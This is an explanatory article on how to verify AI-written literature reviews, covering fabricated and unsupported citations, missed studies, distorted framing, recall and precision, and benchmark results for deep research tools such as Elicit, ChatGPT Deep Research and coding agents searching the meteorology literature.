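# Verifying AI-written literature reviews for omissions and distorted framing

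## What can be wrong with a literature review whose citations are all real?

A literature review describes where the studies on a question agree, where they conflict, and what nobody has yet examined. Scientists write one at the start of a project to learn the field and to find out whether somebody has already done the work. Doctors and officials read reviews because they cannot read hundreds of studies themselves. AI systems can now write a review with dozens of references in minutes, and the best-known complaint about these reviews is that they cite papers that do not exist. A reader can check for this by looking up each reference. But a review whose references are all real can still give a false picture of its field, because important studies are missing or because the writer chose and worded the evidence in a way that favors one conclusion.

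### Narrative and systematic reviews

In a narrative review, an expert reads widely, selects what seems important and summarises it. The reader usually cannot tell what the expert left out, or why. Cochrane, an international network that produces reviews of health research, regards bias as the main problem with this ad hoc searching and selection. Its remedy is the systematic review, a literature review with a documented search and inclusion criteria fixed in advance, meant to find every eligible study.

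A review's criteria for including studies come from its question. In *Chapter 3* of Cochrane's handbook, McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues (2024) ask reviewers to specify the population, the intervention, the alternative it is compared with, the outcomes of interest and the types of study that count. Reviewers may revise these criteria midway if they justify the change, but they must never do so because of the studies' findings. This rule makes it hard to cherry-pick, or select evidence that favours one conclusion, whether on purpose or because of how the search was run.

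According to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*, two or three researchers typically screen tens of thousands of titles and abstracts, and a medical review takes 10 to 14 months. Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024), in *Chapter I* of the handbook, say a review often takes more than two years from the publication of its protocol, which sets out the team's methods in advance.

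### The steps of a deep research tool

A deep research tool is an AI system that plans and runs many searches, reads what it finds and writes a cited report. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes a version in which the user states the goal, edits a proposed research plan, and can watch or interrupt the work. The report comes with citations, a list of the sources used and a history of the tool's activity.

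The underlying system can be quite simple. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) models it as a language model that can take three actions, which are to search the web, fetch a page or stop. A search returns the top few results, each with a title, an address and a short snippet. The model opens some of them, reads the text and uses what it has read to write its next query. After it stops, it writes the report from the pages it has collected. Including the initial plan, the process has six steps: plan, search, select, read, stop and write.

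The agent in *Deep Researcher with Test-Time Diffusion* (2025) stops searching when it has adequately covered its plan or reached a maximum number of rounds. Neither condition depends on how many relevant studies exist. A heading such as "effectiveness" counts as covered once the agent has something to write under it.

A search can also become one-sided without any intent to mislead, because each query depends on earlier reading. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how one early supporting document can lead an agent to issue similar queries, open more supporting results, and stop before it finds any counterevidence. In measurements reported in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), agents likewise drew disproportionately on material from early in the search, and they preferred evidence that many pages repeated over rarer evidence of comparable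 relevance.

### Four faults

A *fabricated citation* is a reference to a paper that does not exist. It arises at the writing step, typically when the model fills a gap with what it learned in training instead of using a page it has opened. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026) distinguish fabricated citations from references to real papers that get a detail wrong, such as the author or year. They checked 641 references from three AI tools of mid-2025 and found 22 fabrications (3%) and 408 references to real papers with at least one wrong detail (64%). ChatGPT Deep Research, the only deep research tool among the three, fabricated none. When they repeated one of their eight projects in July 2026 with ChatGPT Pro 5.5, they found neither kind of error.

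An *unsupported citation* names a real paper that does not support the sentence citing it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes an AI chemistry agent that planned correct syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials. The error can arise during reading, if the tool relies on a search snippet without opening the page, or during writing, if the claim no longer matches its source.

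An *omission* is the absence of a work that the review's own question and criteria call for. It can arise at almost any stage. The plan may lack a subtopic, the query may use the wrong words, the database may be behind a paywall, or the tool may leave a relevant result unopened or stop too soon. An omission can also happen after reading. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) includes a category for relevant evidence that an agent collected but failed to use in its answer. This kind of omission is much easier for a checker to find than a study that no search returned, because the dropped paper still appears in the tool's log.

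Catalogues of agent failures list invented content and shallow searching as separate problems. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) includes both hallucinated citations and shallow search coverage among its 45 failure patterns. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures of that year's agents and attributed 19% to invented content and 16% to gathering too little outside information. These percentages are shares of all the failures they recorded, not rates per report.

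*Distorted framing* means true statements selected, weighted or worded so that the whole misrepresents the evidence. It has four components:

- **Selection** concerns which studies appear at all. It happens while the tool searches, chooses what to open and stops, and again when it decides what to cite.
- **Emphasis** concerns how much room and prominence each study gets. A review can give one trial a paragraph and another half a clause.
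- **Tone** concerns the colour of the words. The same three-point improvement on a symptom scale can be "striking" or "modest".
- **Stated certainty** concerns the strength of the claim: "shows" against "suggests", or "researchers agree" where they do not.

The writing step mainly determines a review's emphasis, tone and stated certainty, though the search can influence them. Yu and colleagues describe agents that find conflicting sources and, without trying to reconcile them, rely on whichever came early or stood out. The contrary source may then get a brief mention or none, and the review sounds more certain than the collected pages justify.

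### Complete with respect to what?

Recall and precision measure how well a search did. Suppose 20 studies meet a review's criteria, and a search returns 30 papers, including 15 of those 20. *Recall* is the share of the relevant works that the search found, here 15/20, or 75%. (Medical researchers call it sensitivity.) *Precision* is the share of the works found that are relevant, here 15/30, or 50%. Raising one tends to lower the other. As *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* explains, broad search terms catch most of the relevant studies but also many irrelevant ones, while a few exact terms miss relevant studies that use different wording.

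Measuring precision requires only the 30 papers in hand and someone to judge them, but measuring recall requires the 20, which nobody can list without a thorough search. Evaluators use a *reference standard*, a list of works against which they score a review's completeness, often the studies included in an existing systematic review. *LOCATE*, an evaluation of search methods for continuously updated reviews, calculates its share of missed studies from such a list. The score can only be as good as the list, because a review loses no points for omitting a study that the reference standard also lacks.

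Both numbers depend on a decision about what counts as relevant. McKenzie and colleagues discuss a review of children under 16 and a study whose participants were aged 12 to 18. If the review requires only that most participants be under 16, the study may well belong. If the age limit is strict, it belongs only if its authors report results for the younger participants separately. Whether leaving the study out is an omission therefore depends on the rule. If the user had asked only for "the research on this treatment in young people", the request wouldn't determine whether the study belonged, and no one could say whether the review was complete.

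The physics comparison by Hell and colleagues has this difficulty. In the project they repeated, on whether a certain kind of field could have driven the rapid expansion of the early universe, the human expert selected 14 papers. ChatGPT Pro 5.5 listed 44, all real and correctly described, but only four were also on the expert's list. The expert had leaned towards foundational field theory while the model had stayed close to cosmology, and Hell and colleagues acknowledge that judgements of relevance are subjective. The model's recall is 29% (4/14) if the expert's list is the standard, but without written criteria, the ten papers that only the expert chose may be omissions or may reflect one physicist's taste. The comparison does show that perfect references are very weak evidence of good coverage.

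### Ten trials, five citations

In this invented example, ten randomised trials have compared a drug with a placebo for the same condition, and all ten meet the review's criteria. Four found a benefit and six detected no difference. A deep research tool starts with a query about the drug's effectiveness and opens two of the favourable trials. It then searches using terms from those two trials, and finds the other two favourable trials and one of the six that detected no difference. The tool stops there because its search plan appears complete. Its report cites these five trials, describes each correctly, and concludes that the treatment works.

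| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Cited papers that exist | 5 of 5 |
| References with correct details | 5 of 5 |
| Descriptions that match the cited trial | 5 of 5 |
| Precision of the reference list | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Recall | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Favourable trials among those cited | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Favourable trials among all that exist | 4 of 10 (40%) |

The review passes every check that starts from its own reference list. Its failures show only when it is compared with the full set of ten trials. Its conclusion might still be true, since a trial can be null because it was too small to detect a real benefit, but readers can't judge that from the review. A proper analysis would weigh the size and precision of all ten results instead of counting how many were positive or null.

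Changing the example slightly shows that omission and distorted framing can occur separately. If the tool had cited two favourable trials and three null ones, recall would still be 50%, but the favourable share would be 40%, as it is in the whole set. The review would be incomplete but would not lean towards either side, at least by this crude count. Suppose instead that the tool cited all ten trials, but gave each favourable one its own paragraph and reduced the six null ones to a remark that "some studies found weaker effects". The emphasis would be lopsided, but a search for missing papers would find nothing wrong because recall would be 100%.

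### What readers check

Reviews can influence important decisions. Cumpston and colleagues note that dozens of Cochrane reviews served as evidence for World Health Organization guidelines on breastfeeding and malaria and for its list of essential medicines. The experienced reviewers who spoke to The New Republic all thought AI tools were far from producing reliable systematic reviews on their own. But researchers already use AI heavily for everyday reading. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic scientists, found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the output after about a third of their requests, for instance by asking for a check or a revision, but that figure excludes any checking they did outside the chat.

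Some researchers who write with AI check its output extensively. In *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight researchers who use AI in their writing, for about 40 minutes each. The participants described a cycle with a manual check after every stage. They checked whether the suggested papers existed and fit the topic, whether the summaries matched the originals, and whether redrafting had changed the meaning. One participant, who pasted titles into Google Scholar to confirm them, said, "I wish I could trust it, but I can't." We can't tell from eight early adopters how common these habits are. But nearly all of this checking concerns papers that are already on the list, and a reader who applied it to the ten-trial review would approve all five citations.

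Reading the report more carefully would not help either. Margaret Foster, who directs evidence synthesis services at a Texas A&M University library, told The New Republic that AI tools give a false sense that everything has been searched, when they do not have access to every database. Xiao and colleagues write that even where a report's conclusion has shifted away from the available evidence, a reader cannot tell from its text whether the cause was what the search found, which documents the agent chose, or when it stopped. In the invented example, an accurate review could match the misleading one word for word if only five trials of the drug had ever taken place, four of them favourable. A reader has to learn that the other five trials exist to tell the two reviews apart.

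## Why is a fake citation cheap to detect and a missing study expensive?

In the ten-trial example, a reader can confirm each of the five cited trials with one lookup, but has to search the field again to learn of the other five. Four premises explain the difference:

1. A citation names one work and usually gives the place to find it, such as a journal, a volume and a page.
2. A claim that a review is complete covers every work that meets the review's criteria, including all the works the review never mentions.
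3. One eligible work outside the review refutes that claim. A search that turns up nothing confirms it only if the search covered every place where an eligible work could be.
4. For most research questions, nobody has a list of those places or of the works in them.

A checker can find out whether a citation is real by looking in the one place it points to. A lucky checker may find a missing study in a minute, but can almost never establish that no study is missing. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, describes a milder case of the same imbalance, in which fact-checking every statement in an essay takes longer than writing it. That case is milder because all the statements to be checked are on the page.

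A citation gives the checker a specific place to look. One match proves that the paper exists, and if the cited pages of the cited volume contain a different article, the reference is wrong, whatever may exist elsewhere. The checker therefore doesn't have to search every library and website to reject it. A missing study comes with no such location, so checking for omissions is open-ended.

### How a program checks references

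Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, built a reference checker that uses no AI. It converts a paper's PDF to plain text, splits the bibliography into entries, and extracts each entry's title, authors, venue and any identifier. It then searches for the work in catalogues of publication metadata such as Crossref and OpenAlex. It accepts only exact matches and flags everything else, showing the closest record with the differences highlighted. A person reviews each flag by checking for a typo, then searching the web, and finally looking at the cited pages.

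Papers often have 30 to over 100 references, and the program leaves about 5 to 10 of them for the person to check. Many of those are false alarms, which can happen when authors cite a preprint whose title has since changed, or when the catalogues include only some of a publisher's papers.

Bienz and colleagues ran the checker on four high-performance computing conferences. They found no mysterious citations in the 2021 proceedings and 38 in the 2025 proceedings, in 13 of 353 papers, all of which had passed peer review. Some of the 38 were garbled titles of real papers. The rest matched nothing, except for one title that turned up on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can upload a paper. Somebody had posted a paper with that title and empty figures on the day of the conference's submission deadline.

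Other checkers produce many more false alarms. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, found 464 suspicious references, but manual checks confirmed only 30 as invented. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five public checkers on 104 references that they had verified by hand. Of these, 71 were sound and 33 had problems ranging from a wrong author to an untraceable work.

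| Checker | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

A person using RefChecker would have had to look at 68 of the 104 references, and more than half of those would have been fine. That is tedious, but the work is limited by the length of the reference list.

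The method is easy enough to apply to a whole literature. Badalova and Mayr describe an audit in *The Lancet* that checked about 97 million references from 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated citations. The share of papers containing at least one fabricated citation rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026. A comparable audit for omissions would need a separate literature search for each of the 2.5 million papers.

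### Fabricated references in deep research tools

*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) reports the most recent test of deep research tools. The researchers asked seven agents to find the primary studies on how calcium binds to a heart protein, ran each agent five times, and checked every reference by hand. Five of the agents, including those built on GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, invented no references. Qwen3.7-Plus invented 27 of its 60 distinct references (45%) and GLM-5.2 invented 20 of 69 (29%). The test covered one narrow topic, with much of the literature dating from the 1980s, so these two high rates may not apply to other fields.

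An audit in *BizSage* (2026), which introduces a research agent for business studies, found no invented works among that agent's 894 citations. It found five invented works in one rival system's citations and two in another's.

Tools that cite web pages can also invent addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) counted an address as invented if it did not load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By that test, two deep research agents from 2025 invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary web search. Most of the agents' invented addresses came from Google's agent, which invented 13.3% of its addresses, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%.

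Models that answer without a robust search step still do badly. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* tested models in 2026 by asking for complete references, and 35.3% of responses from the five models released that year were fabricated. The length of the list matters too. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a test on cardiology topics, no tool invented anything in lists of up to ten references. When asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, all of them after the eleventh place.

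Developers can push these rates down because the check is quick enough to run before the user sees the report. Tay describes one method in *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*. The database gives every retrieved passage an ID, and the model writes that ID after a sentence instead of the full reference. Ordinary code then swaps each ID for the stored reference. If the model makes up an ID, the software catches it because the lookup fails. For web addresses, Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker of 83 lines of code and let them correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell from between 5% and 16% to below 1% in all three. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the same checker but kept proposing addresses that the checker had already flagged.

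### Whether the source supports the sentence

Unsupported citations are harder to catch than fabricated ones. In the *BizSage* audit, about 40% of the valid citations from one rival system came from unrelated fields, and an existence check would have passed them all. A person or a model has to read the source to catch such errors.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, trace these errors to the part of the system that made them. Deep research tools often divide the work among several agents. Searchers condense the pages they retrieve, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch and colleagues compare each agent's output with what that agent received. For a given sentence, an LLM judge (a language model used to score another system's output) works through these steps:

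1. It collects every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If the passages do not fully support it, the agent has hallucinated.
2. It sets aside passages that came without a citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited material.
3. It compares the citations on the sentence with those on the supporting passages. The sentence may carry no citation, or too few to cover what it states.

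The method traces a faulty sentence in the final report backwards, starting with the agent that wrote the report. If that agent passed on its input correctly, the method checks the agent that supplied the input, and so on until it finds an error or reaches an original document.

The main measure, "citation recall", is the share of claims whose cited sources support them, out of all claims that need a citation. Despite its name, it doesn't measure how many of the relevant works a system finds. On 20 research questions, three leading open-source systems scored 58.7% (Nvidia's AI-Q), 28.5% (MS-Agent) and 7.1% (TrajectoryKit).

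Those scores do not mean that the remaining sentences were false. In AI-Q, about 31% of the errors in the final reports were hallucinations, and most of the others were dropped or incomplete citations. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the source. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, did worse overall, and its errors were more serious. Hallucinations made up 95% of them, and it repeatedly attributed invented, precise statistics to real sources. Across the three systems, the agents that summarised one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, and errors mostly began when an agent had to combine several documents.

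Two small changes to AI-Q each raised its citation recall by about five percentage points on a larger set of questions. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the sources in place of the researchers' notes, and the other told it not to use uncited information. The standard errors were three to four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The judge is also fallible, and its labels matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences.

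Hirsch and colleagues had the systems' logs, but a reader with only the finished text must first get hold of the sources. RefVerifier, a tool for peer reviewers, tries to retrieve them automatically. In *RefVerifier*, Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026) report that the tool found the full text for 57.6% of 992 references, and for only 35% in biomedicine. Over half of the papers it could not get had no free copy anywhere. In a test on eight manuscripts, its verdicts matched a human annotator's 71% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the tool was more cautious and gave "partially supported" where the person gave "supported". It took about 11 minutes per paper.

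Checking whether a source supports a claim is therefore slower and less reliable than checking whether the source exists, but the time either check takes is roughly proportional to the number of citations in the report. The work of checking for missing studies depends instead on the size of the literature, so a shorter report is no easier to check for them.

### What a search for missing studies costs

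Systematic reviewers measure the effort of finding studies by the number of records (titles and abstracts) they have to screen. For a review of the cost-effectiveness of physical activity programmes, reviewers screened 4,868 records from 15 databases and other sources to include 50 studies, about 97 records per included study. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) reports this figure, along with 7, 7 and 154 records per included study for three other reviews.

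One person would need about 41 hours to screen the 4,868 records at 120 an hour, a rate that *Reducing waste in collection of quality-of-life data through better reporting* takes from Cochrane's handbook. At 308 an hour, a median from one survey of reviewers, it would take about 16 hours. A second screener doubles the hours in either case, and neither figure includes obtaining and reading the full papers. This number of records is fairly ordinary, as the median was 3,585 across the 259 systematic reviews in *Evaluating the relationship between citation set size, team size and screening methods*. At the high end, a review described in *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* screened 21,116 records to find 25 studies, or about 845 records for each.

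Reviewers can still miss relevant studies after all this work. The physical activity review missed an eligible study that was in one of its databases, because the team's filter for economic studies excluded it. *What works in conservation?* describes a much larger failure in a project on natural pest control that took just over three person-years. The project's search returned 33,852 studies but found only about 56% of a benchmark list of relevant papers. The topic was very broad, and the team had no resources left to refine the search terms.

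### When completeness becomes checkable

The fourth premise is the one that can fail. If somebody does have a list of everything that could count, completeness turns into a finite task. Let *D* be a fixed pool of documents, *C* the inclusion criteria and *R* the works the review includes. The review is complete with respect to the pool if

∀*d* ∈ *D*: *C*(*d*) → *d* ∈ *R*

or in words, if every document in the pool that meets the criteria is in the review. To confirm this, a checker judges each document in *D* that is not in *R*. "Which papers in this conference's 2025 proceedings report a randomised trial?" is a question of this kind, and a patient person could answer it in full.

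Besides a closed pool, the checker needs explicit criteria and searchable full text. Without explicit criteria, two checkers will disagree about *C*(*d*) and neither will be wrong, as with the review of children under 16 and the study of 12-to-18-year-olds. Full text is needed because an abstract may leave out the detail that makes a study eligible, and some records have no abstract. In the three reviews examined in *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, between 7% and 14% of records lacked one.

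The last condition is a log of the search. It lets a checker see which queries the tool ran and which results it discarded, and concentrate on the parts of the pool the tool never reached. Without a log, the checker has to start from nothing. Lau and Golder had this difficulty with Elicit, an AI research assistant that picks the 500 most relevant papers before screening begins. They found that step less transparent and less reproducible than a conventional database search.

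Deep research tools usually meet none of these conditions. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, says they search the live web instead of a fixed corpus, so *D* has no boundary and changes from day to day. Benchmarks avoid this problem by testing a smaller claim. ReportBench, which the survey covers, derives its reference standard from existing expert surveys, so a system can score well by finding what those experts cited.

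Even with a closed pool, the reliability of the answer is limited by the accuracy of the screening. If the pool contains 50 eligible studies and a screener recognises each one 98% of the time, with independent errors, the chance of catching all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

### Would cheaper AI search solve the problem?

One might object that these differences are only a matter of effort, and that the effort required is falling. A commenter on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* expects AI to automate tasks that are hard to verify only because checking takes a lot of work much sooner than other hard-to-verify tasks. If a model can screen 4,868 records in minutes, the 41 hours of work are no longer needed, and anyone who doubts a review can run the search again.

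For a closed pool this seems largely right, provided the model screens accurately. It also helps with the open literature, because some omissions are due to chance. In the test by Romanov and colleagues, the best agent, Opus 4.8, recovered between 37% and 74% of the 19 known papers, depending on the run. Another run would probably have found papers that the first one missed, and a single new eligible paper is enough to prove the first report incomplete.

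If the second run finds nothing new, the first report may have been complete, or both runs may have missed the same papers. Repeating the search won't find a paper that the index lacks, or one that can only be found with a word the model never searches for. Lau and Golder give an example from conventional searching, a review of fertility treatments that had missed four eligible trials. Neither MEDLINE nor Embase, two large medical databases, indexed any of the four, so repeating the search of those databases would have missed them every time.

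Switching to another company's tool is better than rerunning the same one, but the two may be less independent than they look. Tay points out that Undermind, Elicit and Consensus, three competing academic search tools, all depend on free metadata from sources such as Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Semantic Scholar's coverage of monographs and textbooks has gaps, and any tool that relies on it alone will have the same gaps.

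Searching more to reduce omissions may also make a report less accurate. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) raised the number of tool calls that two models could make from 2 to 150. The links kept working and the pages stayed on topic, but the share of cited claims that their sources supported fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. An LLM judge produced these scores. Both models are now several releases old, so newer systems may do better.

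## How much do AI research tools leave out?

Evaluators have scored AI research tools against lists taken from a meteorology review, medical systematic reviews, surveys of AI research and Wikipedia. The tools usually find less than half of the items on these lists, and often less than a quarter. How serious the omissions are depends on what the list contains.

### 102 articles on one weather pattern

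The Spanish plume is a weather pattern associated with severe thunderstorms in western Europe. For a 2025 review, the meteorologist David Schultz and two co-authors searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the journals of two meteorological societies for the exact phrase "Spanish plume". They found 102 peer-reviewed articles, dating from 1968 to 2023. An article either contains the phrase or doesn't, so any of the 102 that a tool misses is an omission.

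Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, set five tools the same search in late July and early August 2026. They told each tool to use the review's four sources, to give evidence that the phrase appeared in every article it reported, and to find as many articles as possible. They kept the review and its list away from the tools. (The search was the first of four tasks. In the other three, the tools worked from copies of the articles.)

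| Tool | Model | Articles found (of 102) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 |
| Claude's web interface, in Research mode | Claude Opus 5 | 7 |
| All five together | | 57 |

Codex and Claude Code are coding agents, which run on the user's own computer and can use its browser. The other three are deep research tools. Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16, so some of the 45 articles that no tool named may be among the 19 that Gemini left unnamed.

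Every article that the tools named exists, although two of the reports attached wrong titles to real articles.

The tools missed important articles as well as minor ones. Of the 102 articles, 84 mention the Spanish plume only in passing, so most of the omissions may matter little. The other 18 discuss the plume at length, and each tool found between 4 and 12 of them. Four articles are specifically about the plume, and the five tools together found three of these. They all missed a 1998 study of storm systems over the UK, published in *Weather*.

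A gap like this may hardly lower a general quality score. In *LLMs for Academic Workflows*, Chaudhry, Hao and Alwahaby (2026) had two experts grade 20 reviews on AI in education. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model, had written the reviews from papers in two open databases. One review, on ethics and algorithmic bias, cited nothing by Wayne Holmes or Ryan Baker, whose work the researchers consider critical to the subject. It still scored 57 out of 75, which counted as "good".

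### Paywalls, blocked robots and scanned pages

In the Spanish plume test, what the tools missed depended in large part on where an article was published. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free to read after a year, and the tools together found 10 of the 11 in the corpus. *Weather* published 35 of the 102 articles, and the tools found 13 of those. The other 22 make up almost half of the 45 articles that no tool named.

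The tools did poorly on *Weather* partly because its publisher, Wiley, offers articles from before about 2005 only as scanned images, so search engines can't match phrases in their text. The tools found 2 of the 11 *Weather* articles from before 2005, compared with 7 of the 11 articles from the same period in other journals.

AI tools can also fail to access free articles. The American Meteorological Society's website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles before logging in through a library. Codex could access the same site and found eight. Google Scholar blocked Codex with a CAPTCHA, a test designed to keep out automated visitors, and cut Claude Code off after 15 results. Web of Science requires a subscription and searches only titles, abstracts and keywords. It returned 11 results for "Spanish plume", while Google Scholar, which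 searches full texts, returned 183.

To test how much access mattered, Al Kalbani and colleagues ran the two coding agents twice with the same prompt, once after clearing the browser's cookies and once after logging in to the University of Manchester's library subscriptions.

| Articles found | Codex, no login | Codex, login | Claude Code, no login | Claude Code, login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 102 | 42 | 82 | 15 | 79 |
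| 62 on Wiley's platform | 21 | 53 | 12 | 53 |
| From before 2000 | 28% | 72% | 6% | 39% |
| From 2020 onward | 59% | 74% | 33% | 93% |

With the login, Codex found almost twice as many articles and Claude Code found five times as many. So a low score on the open web may be a poor measure of how well the model searches. But the login both opened subscription journals and got the agents past websites that had blocked them, and the experiment can't separate these effects. It also covers only one topic with one run per condition, and repeated runs by Romanov and colleagues showed that chance alone can change such scores. Even with the login, one agent missed 20 articles that contain the exact phrase it was looking for, and the other missed 23.

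The differences by year bear on a complaint that Mya Poe of Northeastern University and Dylan Dryer of the University of Maine made in *AI Is Ruining Scholarship*, a 2026 opinion essay in the Chronicle of Higher Education. Academica's *Gen AI's production of “missing-middle” literature reviews harms research* summarises their argument that AI tools cannot access many papers from the 1990s to the early 2020s, so the reviews they write have a "missing middle" and cannot show how a field developed. According to Al Kalbani and colleagues, Poe and Dryer describe reviews that cite a few classics from the 1980s and early 1990s, then a cluster of papers from 2023 onward, and blame publishers' paywalls for the gap.

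The Spanish plume results support part of this. The five tools together found 21 of the 27 articles from 2020 onward (78%), but only 34 of the 71 from 1995 to 2019 (48%). The corpus has four articles from before 1995, too few to tell whether the tools find classics more often than articles from the middle period. The scanned pages of *Weather* may also explain some of the lower rate for 1995 to 2019.

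The paywall explanation fits Codex well, because Codex found about the same share of articles from every period once it had a login. It fits Claude Code less well, because with the same subscriptions Claude Code still found 93% of the recent articles and only 39% of those from before 2000.

### Studies that were in the index all along

Access explains much less in Lau and Golder's test of Elicit. They took four recent evidence reviews, turned each review's question into an Elicit query in February or March 2025, and matched Elicit's screening criteria to the original ones. When Elicit screened its 500 candidates and accepted a study that the human reviewers had not included, Lau and Golder asked the review's authors whether it was eligible.

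| Review | Found by the human review | Found by Elicit | Never among Elicit's 500 | Among the 500, then rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping in young people | 56 of 58 | 16 of 58 | 31 | 11 |
| Cost-effectiveness of physical activity programmes | 50 of 51 | 13 of 51 | 27 | 11 |
| Drugs that widen blood vessels, in fertility treatment | 48 of 52 | 36 of 52 | 12 | 4 |
| Implants or tissue flaps in breast reconstruction | 41 of 45 | 16 of 45 | 21 | 8 |

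(The last two columns count studies from the human reviews only.)

Elicit's recall averaged 39.5%, compared with 94.5% for the original reviews. Lau and Golder cite 90% as the minimum recall for a systematic review. Elicit did best on the fertility review, perhaps because drug trials have clear-cut criteria, and worst on the two public health reviews, where it is harder to say which studies qualify.

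Across the four reviews, 91 studies were missing from Elicit's 500 candidates. Of these, 76 were in Semantic Scholar, the database Elicit searches, so Elicit missed them either because its query didn't match them or because it ranked at least 500 other papers higher. This task was harder than searching for an exact phrase, because a study of cycle lanes may be eligible for the physical activity review without using any of the words in the question.

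Elicit also lost studies during screening. Its 500-paper lists contained 104 of the 195 studies in the human reviews, but it rejected 34 of those 104, about a third. Some of its decisions were erratic. It gave two copies of the same paper different scores, accepting one and rejecting the other. It rejected a breast reconstruction study that met every criterion, because the study's score of 4.8 was too low, yet it accepted other studies with the same score. It also accepted nine physical activity studies from before 2015, although Lau and Golder had told it to exclude them.

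People also miss relevant studies at this step. Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020), in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, ran a randomised trial in which 280 people made almost 25,000 decisions on abstracts from two published systematic reviews. People screening alone missed 13% of the relevant studies, and pairs screening the same abstracts missed 3%. Elicit's loss of a third is clearly worse than either, but the comparison is rough because the topics differ. The human figures also exclude studies that the original searches didn't find.

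Lau and Golder report that Elicit was far more precise than the human searches, at 41.8% against 7.55%, but the two figures measure precision at different stages. Elicit's figure is the percentage of eligible studies among those it accepted after screening, while the human figure is the percentage among all the records the reviewers had to screen. A fair comparison would set Elicit's 500 candidates against the human searches' records, or the studies Elicit accepted against those the reviewers accepted.

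Elicit's developers update it constantly, and Lau and Golder warn that the same question can produce different answers before and after an update. They describe a test from April 2023 in which Elicit found 3 of the 17 studies in a published review (18%). Their own four tests, scored the same way, gave 25%, 24%, 67% and 29%. That looks like progress, although the topics differed. Elicit has changed since early 2025, so none of these figures should be taken as a measure of the current product.

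### Can a tool find what a survey cites?

AI researchers often summarise a field in a survey, a long narrative review that sorts papers into categories. For *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) listed the papers categorised in 72 highly cited surveys about language models, 3,815 in all, or about 53 per survey. They then gave seven deep research tools the title of each survey and asked them to collect and organise the relevant papers. They ran these tests in November and December 2025, and later tested three newer models with web search.

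| Agent | Recall | Precision | Papers listed per survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Late 2025* | | | |
| OpenAI's deep research, built on o3 | 20.92% | 29.29% | 35 |
| Gemini | 15.23% | 18.92% | |
| Grok | 12.82% | 29.35% | |
| Perplexity | 6.61% | 7.47% | |
| DeepSeek | 4.61% | 14.26% | |
| Qwen | 4.35% | 7.83% | 43 |
| Doubao | 3.15% | 3.83% | |
| *Retest* | | | |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 25.14% | 8.00% | 171 |
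| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.75% | 13.73% | 94 |
| Kimi K3 | 20.89% | 18.71% | 66 |

Some of the 2025 scores are unfairly low. Zhang and colleagues told DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao to list only papers with a version on arXiv, a preprint server, so these tools could not return expert-cited papers that were not on arXiv. Gemini's prompt mistakenly described the field as "LLM alignment" for all 72 surveys. OpenAI's score, however, was fairly lucky, since its recall over three runs averaged only 17.8%, with a standard deviation of three percentage points.

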